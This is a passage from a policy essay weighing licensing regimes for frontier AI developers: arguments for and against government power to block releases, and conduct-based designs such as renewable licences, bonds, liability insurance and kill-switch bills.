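The June events gave supporters of licensing a new argument, that the government already blocks models and should do so under known rules. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if it follows a transparent legal process. On 30 June it asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

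Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since an established company can afford a licence more easily than a new one. But it made the first statement on the day it lost access to its own models, when it was losing customers because of a government power to block releases.

Doubts about the administration's legal powers are another reason to involve Congress. In Just Security, J. Benton Heath argued that the administration could not lawfully have made its framework mandatory without statutory authority. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that the export-control rules fit what the Commerce Department did in June. A developer that expects to win in court has less reason to fear losing its licence.

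A licence can also prevent harm that the fear of losing profits would not, because owners ignore losses beyond the value of their company. A regulator that examines a model before release can insist on safeguards that the owners would not choose to pay for. This argument does not depend on the charter value hypothesis, and would hold even if developers earned no rents.

Supporters also point to the failure of voluntary promises. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed a lack of regulation for the poor grades in the institute's previous index, according to Fortune (2025). The weakened pause pledges in the 2026 edition strengthen that argument. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that the June order provides the first thing a mandatory system would need, a government test of when a model has become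 dangerous. But that test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not by itself detect a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

### The case against it

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any administration that inherits such a choke point will use it as a political tool. Conner, who supports regulation, shares the worry. As things stand, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back one company's release while approving a release from a competitor he had invested in.

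Conner's answer is disclosure and court review. These would help more against an open refusal than against quiet pressure, because a developer that needs approval for its next model has good reason not to sue over the last one. Limiting the number of developers would make this problem worse, since an official who wanted to control how AI models answered political questions would have fewer companies to pressure.

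Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should also have First Amendment safeguards, even though courts have not settled whether model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, count as speech.

Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. The government needs Anthropic's and OpenAI's help to test their models, and Anthropic has offered to contribute evaluations, tools and staff. Evaluators who rely on a company's own tests are likely to miss what the company missed. Congress could reduce this dependence by paying for the government's own experts and computing power, or by requiring independent audits.

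Outsiders could also find it harder to examine new models. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5 within three days of its public release, even though the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours looking for such flaws. A release limited to 20 approved companies lets far fewer people look. It also gives attackers less opportunity, so it may be best to give independent researchers early access instead of releasing a dangerous model to everyone.

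OpenAI made a related objection when it launched GPT-5.6. It argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. The company accepted the limits as a short-term step and did not oppose all government testing.

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, whose proposal the James Madison Institute cites, would keep testing voluntary. Developers would show models with new capabilities to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few weeks before release. This needs no new law and gives the government no power to block a release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The most reckless developer is also the most likely to decline. In the *AI Safety Index*, the companies that ignored a voluntary survey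 also had the lowest grades.

### Tying the licence to conduct

A government could license every developer that meets a safety standard, without fixing the number of licences. A developer would lose its licence for breaking the standard, whether or not an accident followed. The threat of losing the licence then works better, because inspectors can catch a gamble that succeeds as well as one that fails. If the example bank kept its charter after every failure but lost it whenever inspectors caught it gambling, they would need to catch it only 22 percent of the time to deter it.

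The advantage is greater for rare disasters. In the earlier example, the owners of a $1.25 trillion developer would gain $17.5 billion by leaving out a $30 billion safeguard against a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. If inspectors had an even chance of noticing the omission, a roughly 3 percent chance of losing the licence once caught would be enough to make the owners install the safeguard. But the regulator must know which safeguards matter, and the institute found that developers' own frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds.

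A renewable licence would make such inspections regular. It could also cover new models separately, so that a developer that broke the rules could keep running its existing models but not release the next one. This penalty is easier to impose than closure because nobody loses a service they already use. The government did something similar with GPT-5.6, when it delayed the new model but left customers with the old ones. The penalty would still hurt a developer that expects most of its profits to come from models it has yet to release.

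A bond is a sum that the developer deposits and loses if it breaks the rules. In the catastrophe example, a bond of $35 billion would make the safeguard worthwhile if there were an even chance of discovering that the developer had skipped it. If the developer lost the bond only after a catastrophe, the bond would have to be $1.75 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. A government that depends on a developer may be more willing to keep the bond than to close the company. But a large fixed bond would keep out small companies, much as the minimum capital requirement kept new banks out of nineteenth-century towns. The size of the bond could instead depend on how dangerous the model is.

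Compulsory liability insurance would work only if developers bore the first part of any loss themselves and premiums rose with risk, unlike premiums for flat-rate deposit insurance.

| Design | What triggers the penalty | Why enforcement is more credible than closure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence | A failed inspection | Existing models can stay in service | The regulator must know what safe conduct is |
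| Bond | A proven breach of the rules | The developer stays open | A large sum keeps out new developers |
| Liability insurance | A claim or a poor risk assessment | Insurers have their own money at stake | No insurer can cover the largest disasters |

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lighter duties for small companies would keep the rules from becoming a barrier to entry, but small companies can also build dangerous models.

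A second bill would make a shutdown order workable by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But officials might not use that power against a supplier they needed.

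Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If the government could enforce the ban, developers would have less to race for. In September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect this bill or two other Senate AI safety bills to advance.

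A government that did fix the number of licences could make its threat of revocation more credible by promising to give any revoked licence to another applicant. This would work only if the applicant were ready to take over. A bank can open with capital, premises and a few experienced staff, but a company barred by law from training frontier models would need computing power, data and researchers before it could replace a licensed developer.
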